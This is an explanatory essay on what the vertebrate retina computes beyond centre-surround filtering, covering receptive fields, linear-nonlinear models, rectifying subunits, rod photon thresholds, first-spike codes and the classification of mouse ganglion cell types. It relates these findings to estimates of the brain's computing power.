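# What the retina computes beyond edge and centre-surround filtering, and what that means for estimates of the brain's computing power

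## The retina's wiring and the idea that it filters images

The retina is a sheet of nerve tissue, a fraction of a millimetre thick, that lines the back of the eye. It turns light into electrical signals, processes them in a few layers of neurons and sends the result along the optic nerve to the brain. Anatomists count it as part of the central nervous system. It is unusually easy to study because an experimenter can choose exactly what light goes in and record the nerve signals that come out. For decades most vision researchers said that the retina adjusts to the light level, sharpens the image and passes it on for the brain to analyse. Estimates of the brain's computing power have used the same description, because the retina is a piece of brain small enough for someone to work out what a computer would need to replace it.

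### From light to nerve impulses

The retina's circuit has five classes of neuron. Light first triggers a chemical reaction in the photoreceptors, which are either rods (for dim light) or cones (for daylight and colour). In the dark, a photoreceptor steadily releases a chemical transmitter onto the cells it contacts. Light lowers the voltage inside the photoreceptor, which reduces the release.

Bipolar cells receive the photoreceptors' signal and carry it inward, and from this point on, brightening and dimming are signalled in separate pathways. Some connections from photoreceptors to bipolar cells preserve the sign of the signal and others invert it (Gollisch and Meister 2010, *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*). A bipolar cell with a sign-preserving connection becomes active when the light dims and belongs to the OFF pathway. One with an inverting connection becomes active when the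 light brightens and belongs to the ON pathway.

Bipolar cells excite ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, whose long fibres (axons) form the optic nerve. OFF bipolar cells mostly end in the outer part of the layer where bipolar and ganglion cells connect, and ON bipolar cells in the inner part. The depth of a ganglion cell's receiving branches in this layer therefore largely determines whether it responds to brightening, dimming or both.

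The other two classes, horizontal and amacrine cells, carry signals mainly sideways. Horizontal cells collect signals from many photoreceptors and feed inhibition back onto them and onto bipolar cells, so each cone's output depends partly on the light falling on its neighbours. Amacrine cells do something similar one layer further in, mostly inhibiting bipolar cells, ganglion cells and each other. Some span a few hundredths of a millimetre, while others stretch across much of the retina. Rod signals pass through their own type of bipolar cell and then a type of amacrine cell, the AII cell, before joining the cone circuits.

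Most retinal neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages. Ganglion cells have to send their output over a long distance, so they use spikes, which are brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size. The timing and number of spikes carry the information. *Functional Characteristics and Diversity of Cat Retinal Ganglion Cells* (Enroth-Cugell and Robson, 1984) reports that most ganglion cells in the cat fire some 20 to 60 spikes per second even when the animal faces a blank, steady screen. A stimulus raises or lowers this rate.

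The human eye has roughly a hundred million photoreceptors and a million ganglion cells. *Human photoreceptor topography* (1990) reports an average of 92 million rods (from 78 to 107 million) and 4.6 million cones, based on eight retinas from seven people. Many texts still give higher figures. Kim, Mahroo and colleagues (2021), for example, repeat the familiar 120 million rods and 6 million cones in *Retinal Ganglion Cells*, close to the 1935 counts that Kolb lists in *Facts and Figures concerning the human retina*. *Topography of ganglion cells in human retina* (1990) gives between 0.7 and 1.5 million ganglion cells, a twofold difference between healthy eyes. Dividing the average photoreceptor count by these figures gives about 65 to 140 photoreceptors for each fibre in the optic nerve.

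The squeeze from photoreceptors to ganglion cells is very uneven, and it disappears in the fovea, the spot barely a millimetre wide that people aim at whatever they want to see clearly. In *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a block of one human fovea about 0.18 mm wide. They counted 313 cones, 268 horizontal cells, 912 bipolar cells, 293 amacrine cells and 599 ganglion cells, so ganglion cells outnumber cones almost two to one. Most of the ganglion cells are midget cells, which have small receptive fields. There are 280 in the OFF pathway and 256 in the ON pathway, close to one of each per cone.

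### Receptive fields and the response to an edge

The receptive field of a ganglion cell is the patch of the image where changes in light affect the cell. Haldan Keffer Hartline introduced the idea in the 1930s and 1940s while recording from the frog's optic nerve. He found that each fibre responded in much the same way wherever in its patch the light fell.

In *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, Kuffler (1953) reported a different arrangement in the cat. He held a fine electrode against single ganglion cells in the intact eye and moved a spot of light 0.2 mm wide over the surrounding retina. One typical cell fired when a spot at the centre of its field came on. It fired when a spot half a millimetre away went off, and at both moments when the spot was in between. Other cells had the reverse layout. This pattern, in which a middle and an outer ring respond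 to light with opposite sign, is called the centre-surround receptive field. Kuffler also noticed that the surround faded when the background light was bright and came back when it was dim, so even these first maps were not quite fixed.

To see what such a field is good for, consider a row of ON cells, each responding to one point of an image and its two neighbours. Each cell subtracts half the light at each neighbour from the light at its own point. The image is dim (10 units) on the left and brighter (20 units) on the right.

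| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Away from the edge, the centre and surround cancel because the weights add up to zero, giving 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 on the left and 20 − 10 − 10 = 0 on the right. Only the two cells beside the edge have nonzero sums, with 10 − 5 − 10 = −5 at position 4 and 20 − 5 − 10 = +5 at position 5. Adding 50 units of light to the whole row, as if a cloud had moved off the sun, would not change the bottom line of the table.

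If each unit changes the firing rate by one spike per second from a baseline of 40, the cell on the dark side drops to 35 and the one on the bright side rises to 45. OFF cells, whose signs are reversed, would do the opposite. Enroth-Cugell and Robson point out a practical reason to have both. A strong dark stimulus can silence an ON cell, which then can't signal anything darker, whereas an OFF cell responds to the same stimulus by firing faster. The cancellation is also imperfect in real cells, so when the whole screen in front of a cat dims, the cell's rate shifts slightly for a moment and then recovers.

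Real fields are smooth and two-dimensional, so modellers usually replace the three weights with the difference of two bell-shaped curves, one narrow and one wide:

$$S(x) = k_c\, e^{-x^2/2r_c^2} - k_s\, e^{-x^2/2r_s^2}$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the middle of the field, $k_c$ and $k_s$ are the strengths of the centre and surround, and $r_c$ and $r_s$ are their widths, with $r_c$ smaller than $r_s$. *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection* also uses this formula in its computer-vision model.

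### The linear-nonlinear model

The weights so far cover space only. A ganglion cell also takes a little time to respond, and it cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. The linear-nonlinear (LN) model adds both facts. Let $s(x,t)$ be the light at place $x$ and time $t$, measured as a deviation from the average so that it can be negative. The firing rate is

$$r(t) = N\Big(\sum_{x,\tau} w(x,\tau)\, s(x,\,t-\tau)\Big)$$

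where $w(x,\tau)$ is the weight on light that fell at place $x$ a time $\tau$ ago. The sum boils the recent movie down to a single number, and $N$ is a fixed curve that converts that number to a firing rate. Typically $N$ stays near zero for low inputs, climbs, and eventually flattens out. Roska and Meister (2014), in *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features*, stress that the curve changes only how the cell encodes the sum. Everything about which feature of the image matters sits in the weights.

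The number of weights to find can be large. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives the example of a colour display with only 256 pixels, refreshed 75 times a second, and a cell whose memory lasts 200 milliseconds, which makes 256 × 3 colours × 15 frames = 11,520 weights. To find them, experimenters show the retina white noise, a flickering checkerboard in which every square takes a new random brightness on every frame. They record the cell's spikes and average the stretches of flicker that preceded them. The result, called the spike-triggered average, is proportional to $w$.

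An example with two pixels shows why the average works. Suppose a cell uses only the first pixel, so $w = (1, 0)$. The flicker pattern (2, 1) and its mirror image (2, −1) both give a weighted sum of 2, so on average they cause the same number of spikes. They also appear equally often if the noise makes patterns of equal strength equally likely. Their average is (2, 0), which points along $w$. Every pattern has such a mirror image, so whatever does not lie along $w$ cancels out over a long enough recording.

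Once the weights are known, the experimenter computes the weighted sum for every moment of the recording, groups the moments with similar sums, and plots each group's mean spike count against the sum to get the curve $N$. For ganglion cells in the macaque monkey, Chichilnisky fitted the points closely with a smooth S-shaped function that has only three adjustable numbers, for the maximum rate, the sensitivity and the drive the cell receives without any stimulus. The weights looked much as Kuffler would have expected. The average for one ON cell showed a bright patch with a faint darker ring around it 45 milliseconds before a spike, and nothing that happened more than about 200 milliseconds before the spike made any difference.

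The mirror-image argument assumes that the cell depends on a single weighted sum. The procedure will generally return a set of weights and a curve even for a cell that works some other way, so a tidy centre-surround map is not evidence that a cell is a centre-surround filter. The map can even be blank for a cell that responds vigorously. If a cell fired equally hard for brightening and for dimming, its spike-triggered average would be zero.

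### Why the picture became standard

There were good reasons to see the retina as a sharpening filter with automatic exposure control. The optic nerve has fewer cells than any other stage of the visual pathway, and neighbouring points in natural scenes tend to have similar brightness. A retina that sent the raw brightness of every point would use most of its fibres to send redundant information. Subtracting the local average removes much of this redundancy, and adjusting sensitivity to the prevailing light keeps the signals within range.

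It also suited the available methods. In the mid-1960s Enroth-Cugell and Robson began testing cat ganglion cells with sine-wave gratings, patterns of smoothly alternating light and dark bars that researchers had recently adopted for measuring human vision. If a cell simply adds up weighted light, its responses to gratings of different fineness predict its response to any image whatsoever, since any image is a sum of gratings. The two expected to put numbers on Kuffler's cells and nothing more. Instead they found that the cells fell into two groups. X cells added up light much as the theory required. Y cells did not: when the dark and light halves of the field's centre changed places, leaving the total light the same, an X cell stayed quiet and a Y cell fired a burst at every swap. (The explanation, which involves small subunits that pass only one sign of signal, belongs with the question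 of what counts as a computation.)

White noise later made it easy to fit the LN model to many cells at once, and researchers kept using this method. The mouse study *Functional characterization of retinal ganglion cells using tailored nonlinear modeling* (2019) calls an LN model fitted to white noise the predominant way to characterise ganglion cells. Gollisch and Meister say that textbooks and reviews almost universally adopted the filter view, including a 1999 review that Meister co-wrote.

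There was always an alternative to the idea that the retina only filters images. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin and colleagues (1959) found four kinds of fibre in the frog's optic nerve, each responding to its own kind of local pattern largely regardless of the overall light level. For a long time researchers could treat the frog, and the direction-selective cells that Horace Barlow and colleagues described in the rabbit in 1964, as special cases.

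### Too many cell types

In 2010, Gollisch and Meister objected to the filtering view on anatomical grounds. Anatomists had by then distinguished at least 50 types of neuron in the vertebrate retina, with precise and often peculiar wiring. Image sharpening and light adaptation don't require so many types or such elaborate wiring. The horseshoe crab does both within its layer of photoreceptors, where each receptor's activity inhibits its neighbours. These two functions therefore leave the purpose of the other cell types unexplained.

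The count of cell types has since gone up. Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of around 130 types in most mammals in *Eyewire II*, a reconstruction of mouse retina. At least 80 per cent of these are amacrine and ganglion cells. For humans, *Integrated multi-omics single cell atlas of the human retina* combines gene-activity data on about 2.4 million cells from 55 donors and identifies more than 110 types.

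This is a strong hint, but not proof. Some of the variety only divides labour. Colour vision needs several kinds of cone, night vision has its own circuit, and having ON and OFF pathways doubles much of the rest. The human fovea is also evidence against the idea that every retina does a lot of exotic computation. In the block that Kim and colleagues reconstructed, three pathways account for over 95 per cent of the ganglion cells. The dominant midget cells are about as close to plain light sensors as ganglion cells get, since each one in the fovea is excited mainly by one bipolar cell, which is itself driven mainly by one cone. For the sharpest part of human vision, the old picture of the retina as a filter may be roughly right.

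Even there, the block contained 19 types of amacrine cell. The most numerous was the AII cell, which carries rod signals at night, although the region has almost no rods. The AII cell is evidently active in daylight too, so a division of labour between night and day does not explain its abundance there. Kim and colleagues suggest that part of its daytime role is to carry inhibition from the ON to the OFF pathway.

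Counting cells reveals only part of what the retina computes. Learning the rest requires recording how ganglion cells respond to stimuli more like the visual world than a spot or a flickering checkerboard. The results also matter for estimates of the brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec and others made such estimates by working out how much computing power a computer needs to do the retina's job, then scaling up to the whole brain. Their estimates are only as good as their description of that job. If sharpening and light adaptation leave out most of what the retina does, the starting figure could be too low, unless the missing computations take little computing power.

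## When a neural response counts as a computation

Whether the filter picture leaves out most of what the retina does depends on what counts as more than filtering. Gollisch and Meister suggest that a computation should give an explicit answer to a specific question, such as whether something is moving at a certain spot or where a moving target is now. Sometimes the firing of one cell is the answer. When the answer is spread across many cells, it counts as explicit if a later neuron could get it in one step, by multiplying each cell's activity by a fixed weight and adding the results.

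Without the restriction to weighted sums, no retinal response would count as a computation, because the photoreceptors' signals already contain all the visual information the brain will ever get, and a brain with unlimited processing could answer any visual question from them. Weighted sums are a reasonable limit because they are roughly what a single neuron can do with its inputs, and an animal dodging a predator has little time for more.

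### Why a linear filter computes nothing new

Suppose that photoreceptor $i$ has signal $s_i$ and that each ganglion cell $j$ simply adds these signals with its own weights $w_{ji}$. A neuron in the brain then adds up the ganglion cells with weights $c_j$:

$$\sum_j c_j \Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\, s_i\Big) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j c_j w_{ji}\Big) s_i$$

The bracket on the right is also a fixed weight for each photoreceptor, so the brain neuron could get the same result directly from the photoreceptors. In the edge example with the row of eight lights, a neuron connected directly to three photoreceptors with weights −½, 1 and −½ would produce the same −5 and +5. Gollisch and Meister conclude that a retina that only filters performs no computation. The filtering may still be useful, for example by reducing the number of nerve fibres needed.

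Real ganglion cells are not quite linear, because they can't fire fewer than zero spikes, so the boundary is less clear than the rule suggests. Suppose an ON cell and an OFF cell watch the same spot and are both silent at rest. If the spot brightens by 3 units, the ON cell fires 3 spikes and the OFF cell none. If it dims by 3, the OFF cell fires 3 and the ON cell none. Their total is 3 spikes either way, which is the size of the change regardless of its sign, and no weighted sum of photoreceptor signals can give that. Under the rule, then, even two textbook cells compute something. But if both cells fire 40 spikes at rest, the counts become 43 and 37, or 37 and 43, and the total is always 80, so the pair no longer computes the size of the change. How nonlinear a cell's response is over the range of light changes it normally encounters therefore matters more than whether it is nonlinear at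 all.

Roska and Meister draw the boundary slightly differently. They call a cell a pixel sensor if an LN model describes its responses to most visual stimuli, even though that model ends in a fixed nonlinear curve.

### Rectifying before adding

Rectification passes signals of one sign and blocks those of the other. A cell's response depends heavily on whether this happens before or after the cell adds up its inputs. For example, the cat's Y cell fires whenever the light and dark halves of its field change places, because its inputs are rectified before they are added.

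In a hypothetical example, a Y cell's receptive field contains four subunits, small regions whose signals the circuit processes separately before summing them. A grating lies across them, with each bar as wide as one subunit. When the light and dark bars swap, the light on the four subunits changes by +1, −1, +1 and −1.

| Event | Change in each subunit | Add | Add, then rectify | Rectify, then add |
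|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars swap | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bars swap back | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole field brightens | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole field dims | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column shows a response to both swaps. Changing the weights would not help a linear cell, because a weighted sum always gives opposite results for a pattern and its mirror image. A cell that scored 2 for the first swap would have to score −2 for the second. The Y cell signals whether the local pattern has just shifted, so its response meets the criterion. That response loses information, however. The cell's firing does not distinguish one swap from the other, and two Y cells responding to different parts of a moving texture can fire with the same time course.

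Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1966), in *The Contrast Sensitivity of Retinal Ganglion Cells of the Cat*, found that gratings drifting across the field greatly raised the average firing rate of Y cells but not of X cells. Hochstein and Shapley (1976) measured how nonlinear each cat cell was, and the values fell into two separate groups. Y cells also respond to gratings much finer than their receptive fields, which makes sense if the relevant units are smaller subunits within those fields.

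The bipolar cell is the usual candidate for the subunit. It is the right size, and Roska and Meister explain how its output synapse, where it passes on its signal, can rectify. At rest, the cell's voltage is below the level that opens the calcium channels controlling transmitter release, so the synapse releases very little. A rise in voltage increases release, but a fall can hardly reduce it. Bipolar cells also tend to respond briefly to changes, so a stationary pattern leaves the Y cell quiet.

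In primates, some of the rectification probably happens before the bipolar cells' output synapse. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, recorded from macaque horizontal cells, which get all their input from before that synapse. The cells' voltage changed every time the bars of a grating swapped, which should not happen if all the rectification occurs at the synapse. Relative to the response to a uniform spot, the effect was about half as strong as in parasol cells, a large type of primate ganglion cell. It appeared with bars as narrow as 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre, about the spacing between cones in the outlying retina studied. Raval and colleagues trace most of the effect to the cones, which respond more strongly to dimming than to an equal brightening. Part of the nonlinearity therefore arises before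 the retina's pathways separate, so many ganglion cell types share it. Schreyer and Gollisch (2021) had already found nonlinear responses inside bipolar cells.

Primate parasol cells and the larger smooth cells behave much like the cat's Y cells, according to *Behavioral signatures of Y-like neuronal responses in human vision*. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* reports that marmoset ganglion cells also respond to patterns that leave the total light unchanged. Even primate OFF midget cells, which researchers often cite as linear, have rectifying subunits. These show up when experimenters stimulate individual cones, but coarser stimuli can easily miss them. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* matched the subunits to the wiring from cones to midget bipolar cells.

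### Catching single photons

The same method helps animals see in the dark. On a moonless night, fewer than one rod in 10,000 absorbs a photon in the fifth of a second over which a rod adds up light, but every rod produces electrical noise constantly. A rod bipolar cell in the mouse collects signals from about 20 rods, so it must separate one rod's faint signal from the noise of all of them.

Field and Rieke (2002), in *Nonlinear Signal Transfer from Mouse Rods to Bipolar Cells*, measured the noise in single mouse rods and found that its typical size was 0.27 times the average response to one photon. If a bipolar cell simply added the signals of 20 rods with independent noise, the noise would grow by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, to 1.2 times the size of the one-photon response. The cell would then usually fail to detect a single photon.

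Field and Rieke found something quite different in the bipolar cells. A flash that should have caused 6 to 12 photon absorptions among the rods feeding one cell produced no response in 9 of 20 trials, which would be practically impossible if every photon signal got through. They then tried two models. In the first, the cell added the signals from its rods and then applied a threshold. A sharp threshold eliminated responses to the dimmest flashes, while a gradual one could not reproduce the clear difference between response and no response. The second model, which fitted the data, applied a threshold to each rod's signal separately and then added the signals that passed.

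The best-fitting threshold was 1.3 times the average single-photon response, so high that about 75 per cent of real photon signals fall below it. Gollisch and Meister cite another mouse experiment with an estimated loss nearer 50 per cent. A rough calculation shows why such a high threshold is useful. If 100 of a million rods have caught a photon and the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold at half the average photon response would pass nearly 90 real signals and about 32,000 false ones. A threshold at 1.3 times the average would pass about 25 real signals and roughly one false one.

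Field and Rieke estimate that, near the limit of vision, the threshold improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 350-fold compared with simply adding the signals. The best possible threshold, 1.2, would improve it 420-fold. In light 100 times brighter, the gain shrinks to about fourfold, and a lower threshold would do better. OFF bipolar cells in the same retina pass on rod signals without a threshold. The threshold probably results from saturation. In the dark, a rod releases so much transmitter that the bipolar cell's side of the synapse is already responding as much as it can, so a small dip in release makes no difference.

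In both the Y cell and the rod pathway, a circuit filters each input, rectifies it and then adds the results. The rod pathway makes explicit whether a photon has probably landed in a small patch of retina.

### Encoding a new image in the first spikes

Human eyes move in jumps and pause for about a third of a second between them. People can grasp what a picture shows from a 100-millisecond glimpse. That leaves little time for counting spikes, so some researchers have looked for information in the timing of the first spikes.

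Gollisch and Meister describe a type of salamander ganglion cell, the fast-OFF cell, that uses timing in this way. *Computing Complex Visual Features with Retinal Spike Times* reports a typical experiment, in which the screen was uniformly grey until a grating appeared at one of eight positions. Fast-OFF cells typically fired a burst wherever the grating fell, so whether a cell fired gave little information about the grating's position. But the delay before the burst shifted systematically with position.

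These cells take excitation from both ON and OFF bipolar cells, and the circuit rectifies the signal from each small subunit before the cell adds them. Any change within the field makes the cell fire, because brightening in one place does not cancel dimming in another. The ON pathway is slower, so the first spike comes early if the field turns dark, late if it turns bright, and at an intermediate delay if the field straddles a border. Raising the contrast changes the number of spikes and shifts all the delays, but the differences between cells' delays stay the same. A weighted sum of photoreceptor signals would instead grow with contrast. A brain neuron that added up only the earliest spikes would get a quick map of the places that had just gone dark.

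The evidence outside the salamander is weaker. Gollisch and Meister cite archerfish recordings in which the delay of the first burst also carried much of the image information, though the circuit responsible is unknown. In *Rapid neural coding in the mouse retina*, Portelli, Barrett and colleagues (2014) looked for the salamander pattern in 469 ganglion cells from five mouse retinas. They found no pair of cells whose relative delays clearly tracked the grating, and attributed this to the cells' high spontaneous firing. That is plausible, since the first spike after a new image may be unrelated to the image. The order of first spikes across the whole population was still specific to each grating, so mice may have a looser version of the code.

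### Three hard cases

Light adaptation is part of the older view of the retina as a filter, but it meets the criterion better than one might expect. Suppose a page reflects 80 per cent of the light and its print reflects 20 per cent. Under 100 units of light indoors, the eye receives 80 units from the page and 20 from the print. Under 10,000 units in sunlight, it receives 8,000 and 2,000. Dividing each value by the average of the two gives 1.6 and 0.4 in both cases. The retina does something close to this, since its sensitivity falls roughly in inverse proportion to the average light. It needs to adapt because daily light levels span about nine powers of ten, while a spiking neuron's range covers about two.

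Whether adaptation counts as a computation depends on what we treat as the input. If the input is light and the output is ganglion cell activity, adaptation looks like a real computation, because it involves division, which a fixed weighted sum can't do. But much of that division happens inside the photoreceptors. If we start from their output, as Gollisch and Meister do, the rest of the retina has much less left to do.

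Adaptation is also hard to separate from feature extraction. Raval and colleagues showed macaque horizontal cells a patch of a natural image that was mostly a little darker than the background, but a bright branch running through it made its average brighter. A uniform disc matched to the image's weighted average lowered one cell's voltage, while the image raised it. Each cone adapts to its own light, so the dark parts of the image counted for more. The effects of such nonlinearities can also offset one another. *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity* reports that adaptation in the cones helps make one primate cell type, the ON parasol cell, surprisingly insensitive to fine structure in natural images.

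The second hard case is a feature that no single cell signals. Gollisch and Meister's example is the position of a moving target. Suppose three ganglion cells have fields centred at 0, 100 and 200 micrometres along the retina, and they fire 1, 4 and 3 spikes. Weighting each position by its spikes gives (0 + 400 + 600) / 8 = 125 micrometres. This readout is more than a weighted sum because it also divides by the total number of spikes. If that total hardly changes, a weighted sum is nearly enough, but if it varies a lot, a downstream circuit must also do the division. A similar average over the photoreceptors would also locate a lone bright dot, but it would give the dot's position some tens of milliseconds ago, and the retina adds a correction for that delay.

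That correction raises the third problem, because it comes from receptive fields with some width, responses that fade quickly and gain control, which turns down a cell's sensitivity after strong activity. These are ordinary parts of the retina, and nothing in the circuit looks as if it evolved to predict motion. That doesn't disqualify the correction, because the criterion concerns what another neuron could read out and not why the circuit exists. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* describes a model that developed a relative-latency code like the salamander's, so such codes can also emerge as by-products.

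This criterion is broad, because almost any nonlinear circuit makes something newly available to a weighted sum, and most of those things will be of no use to the animal. Calling a response a computation in a stronger sense takes evidence that the animal uses it. Gollisch and Meister cite a case in the frog. When a large dark shape expands over the frog's eye, certain ganglion cells fire in synchronised waves. A drug that blocks the waves also stops the frog from escaping.

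### The argument over bug detectors

For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin and colleagues placed a frog in front of a metal hemisphere and used magnets to move objects over its inner surface. The most surprising of the four kinds of fibre they described responded to small dark objects with curved outlines. These fibres responded well to a dark square slightly wider than the receptive field when it entered corner first, but not when it entered edge first.

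Lettvin and colleagues then moved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, through the receptive field of such a fibre, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved over the stationary photograph, but not when the same object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", though they stressed that their interpretation applied only to the frog.

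They used flies and flowers rather than spots of light because, they argued, flashing lights at a man who reports types of cloud to a weather station would not teach anyone his vocabulary. They also declined to vary the stimulus systematically, because a changing pattern has too many properties for anyone to test every combination. They preferred instead to name the quality that excited each fibre most.

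Later researchers considered this anecdotal, because an experimenter who chooses stimuli by intuition will probably find what he had in mind. The next generation used gratings and white noise, which sampled the possible images without favouring any. Nearly all the resulting maps showed a centre and a surround, so researchers naturally concluded that the interesting computations happened later, in the brain.

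Gollisch and Meister reply that the stimuli were at fault. Cells that fire when an object moves against its background have ordinary centre-surround maps under white noise, because white noise almost never contains such an event. A rough calculation supports this. Take a patch of five by five squares in a checkerboard whose squares turn black or white at random. For the next frame to show the same patch shifted one square to the left, 20 squares have to match, which happens about once in a million frames, or once in four hours at 75 frames a second. The full event would be even rarer, because the background would also have to stay still or move together, and the motion would have to last more than one frame.

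This is a good answer to the claim that the maps had settled the matter, but it does not show that a cell should be named after whatever excites it. Roska and Meister concede that every known ganglion cell responds to a small spot flashed in the middle of its receptive field, including the cells that supposedly detect moving objects. They argue that these cells are still selective within the range of normal scenes, because things rarely appear out of nowhere in natural vision, except after a blink. They say researchers still need to test this for each cell type, for instance with video from tiny cameras on the heads of freely moving rodents.

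They expect the dispute to end in a compromise, with a few cell types as pixel sensors and many others as feature detectors. But a single type can act as both. *Multiplexed computations in retinal ganglion cells of a single type* describes a type of OFF cell in the rat that responds almost linearly to a randomly moving bar in the middle of its receptive field, but strongly nonlinearly when the bar is far away.

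## The types of ganglion cell and what each reports

The finding that one type of rat ganglion cell acts as both a pixel sensor and a feature detector depends on the recorded cells belonging to one type. Retina researchers judge this by four criteria. Cells of one type have dendrites (the branches that receive input) of the same shape, ending at the same depth in the layer where bipolar cells contact them. Together they cover the retina evenly. They have the same characteristic genes switched on, and they respond to light in the same way. Baden, Berens and colleagues (2016), in *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse*, give a similar list and note a long-running debate over whether such criteria are enough to define a type.

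The brain area that a cell's axon reaches could serve as a fifth criterion. That would raise the number of types a good deal, because mouse ganglion cells send axons to more than 40 brain areas. The big mouse surveys don't use this criterion.

### Covering the retina evenly

The brain can use a cell type's signal, such as one for upward motion, across the whole visual field only if cells of that type cover every part of the retina. Anatomists measure this with the coverage factor, the number of cells of a type per square millimetre multiplied by the area each one covers. A type with 100 cells per square millimetre, each covering 0.02 square millimetres, has a coverage factor of 2, so a point on the retina lies within the fields of two cells on average.

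Baden and colleagues sorted mouse cells into groups by light response, then used the coverage factor to check the groups. The average was 2.0, but one group, which responded to edges moving in particular directions, reached 7.7. That is far too high for a single type, so the group probably contained four types with different preferred directions, each with a factor of about 1.9. A value far below 1 would suggest that the sorting had split one type in two.

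In the mouse retina, the dendrites of neighbouring ganglion cells of the same type overlap considerably, although anatomists used to expect little overlap. Bae, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Museum of Retinal Ganglion Cells with Dense Anatomy and Physiology*, found typical coverage factors between 2 and 3, and in one type as many as five cells overlapped at some points. The total length of dendrite per unit area was nearly the same everywhere, because each cell's branches were sparser where many cells overlapped.

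Bae and colleagues proposed this constant density as the new rule. To test a group of cells, they moved and rotated the cells at random 10,000 times and checked whether the real arrangement was more even than 99 per cent of the random ones. Of their 47 groups, 24 passed. Some well-established types failed, apparently because the patch of retina contained only four or six of their cells. A mixture of two evenly spread types would pass, so the team also required a coverage factor in the normal range, roughly 1.5 to 3.5. A mixture's coverage factor is the sum of the two types' factors, which would usually exceed that range.

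### When the criteria disagree

Ganglion cells can respond alike and still be different types. Alpha cells are ganglion cells with unusually large bodies, found in more than 30 mammal species. In mice, Baden and colleagues found smaller cells whose responses closely matched those of two alpha types. They counted these as separate "mini alpha" types because the smaller cells lacked a protein that marks alpha cells and covered the retina independently of the alpha cells.

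Cells that share most of their gene activity can also do different jobs. In *Single-cell profiles of retinal ganglion cells differing in resilience to injury*, Tran, Shekhar and colleagues (2019) found that cells preferring upward motion and cells preferring downward motion fell into one genetic group. The researchers could tell the two apart only by looking at two particular genes. Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022), in *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, found that three types of direction-selective cell matched a single genetic group.

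The most awkward case is a mouse type known only as type 25. It makes up 5.8 per cent of the cells that Bae and colleagues classified and covers the retina as a type should, yet Goetz and colleagues failed to find it in thousands of recordings. Its responses in the earlier data were very weak, so Goetz and colleagues suspect that it doesn't respond to standard test stimuli and that experimenters keep overlooking it.

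Light responses are a particularly unreliable criterion because they depend on the test. One type in Goetz and colleagues' classification responds to brightening of a small spot but to dimming of a large one, so an experimenter who only flashed the whole screen would label it an OFF cell. Ströh and colleagues found that some mouse cell types responded differently from one recording site to the next, probably because the retina was still adapting to earlier stimuli.

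Researchers are most confident in a cell type when independent criteria pick out the same cells. Textbook accounts of the mouse listed three alpha types: one with a lasting response to dimming, one with a brief response to dimming, and one with a lasting response to brightening. Krieger, Qiao and colleagues (2017), in *Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina*, suspected that a type was missing. They recorded from 91 fluorescently labelled alpha cells and found four clearly separate kinds of response. The new cells fired briefly at brightening, had dendrites at a different depth from those of the other three types, and carried the alpha marker protein.

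### How the mouse count grew

Around 2010, anatomists distinguished 15 to 20 types of mouse ganglion cell by shape. The largest survey of light responses at the time, by Farrow and Masland, sorted about 450 cells into at least 12 types. Four later studies, each using a different method, found many more types.

Baden and colleagues filled cells with a dye whose brightness tracks their activity, and recorded 11,210 cells from 50 retinas while showing them a flickering screen, moving bars, random noise, and green and blue light. A program then grouped the cells by response. More than a third of the cells it could group were amacrine cells, many of which lie in the same layer as ganglion cells. The rest were ganglion cells, which formed 32 groups. Baden and colleagues thought the total number of types was probably nearer 40, because cells in some groups overlapped more than expected for a single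 type and the analysis had discarded some weakly responding cells.

Bae and colleagues sorted cells by anatomy alone. Nearly 30,000 online volunteers traced 396 ganglion cells in electron microscope images of a patch of one mouse retina, 0.3 by 0.35 millimetres. The 381 cells complete enough to classify fell into 47 groups. Of these groups, 33 qualified as confirmed types, and they contained 84 per cent of the cells.

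Tran and colleagues measured gene activity in 35,699 single cells to find out why some ganglion cells survive injury to the optic nerve and others die. They found 45 groups, or 46 after separating the cells that respond most to upward motion from those that respond most to downward motion. The rarest group held 0.15 per cent of the cells and the most common held 8.4 per cent.

Goetz and colleagues recorded 1,859 cells one at a time so that they could centre spots of 12 sizes on each cell, which is impossible when recording hundreds of cells at once. They sorted the cells by hand into 42 types, so their expectations could have influenced the result. As a check, they trained a program to identify cells from the spot responses alone. It chose the right type out of 34 in 59 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent by chance. They estimated that their types covered 89 per cent of mouse ganglion cells.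 In one small patch where they tried to record every cell, they could identify 42 of 54 cells, or 78 per cent.

These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement on roughly 40 to 47 types is good evidence for that range. Newer work has not changed the total much. Ströh and colleagues have traced more than 4,000 ganglion cells in nearly a square millimetre of mouse retina and found almost all the well-known types, but their catalogue is unfinished. In *Intrinsic electrical diversity of PV+ retinal ganglion cells*, Király, Zeck and Werginz (2026) studied mouse cells that share one marker protein and found five groups, one of which matched no known type. A 2026 review, *Applications of single-cell transcriptomics in glaucoma research*, still gives the number as over 45.

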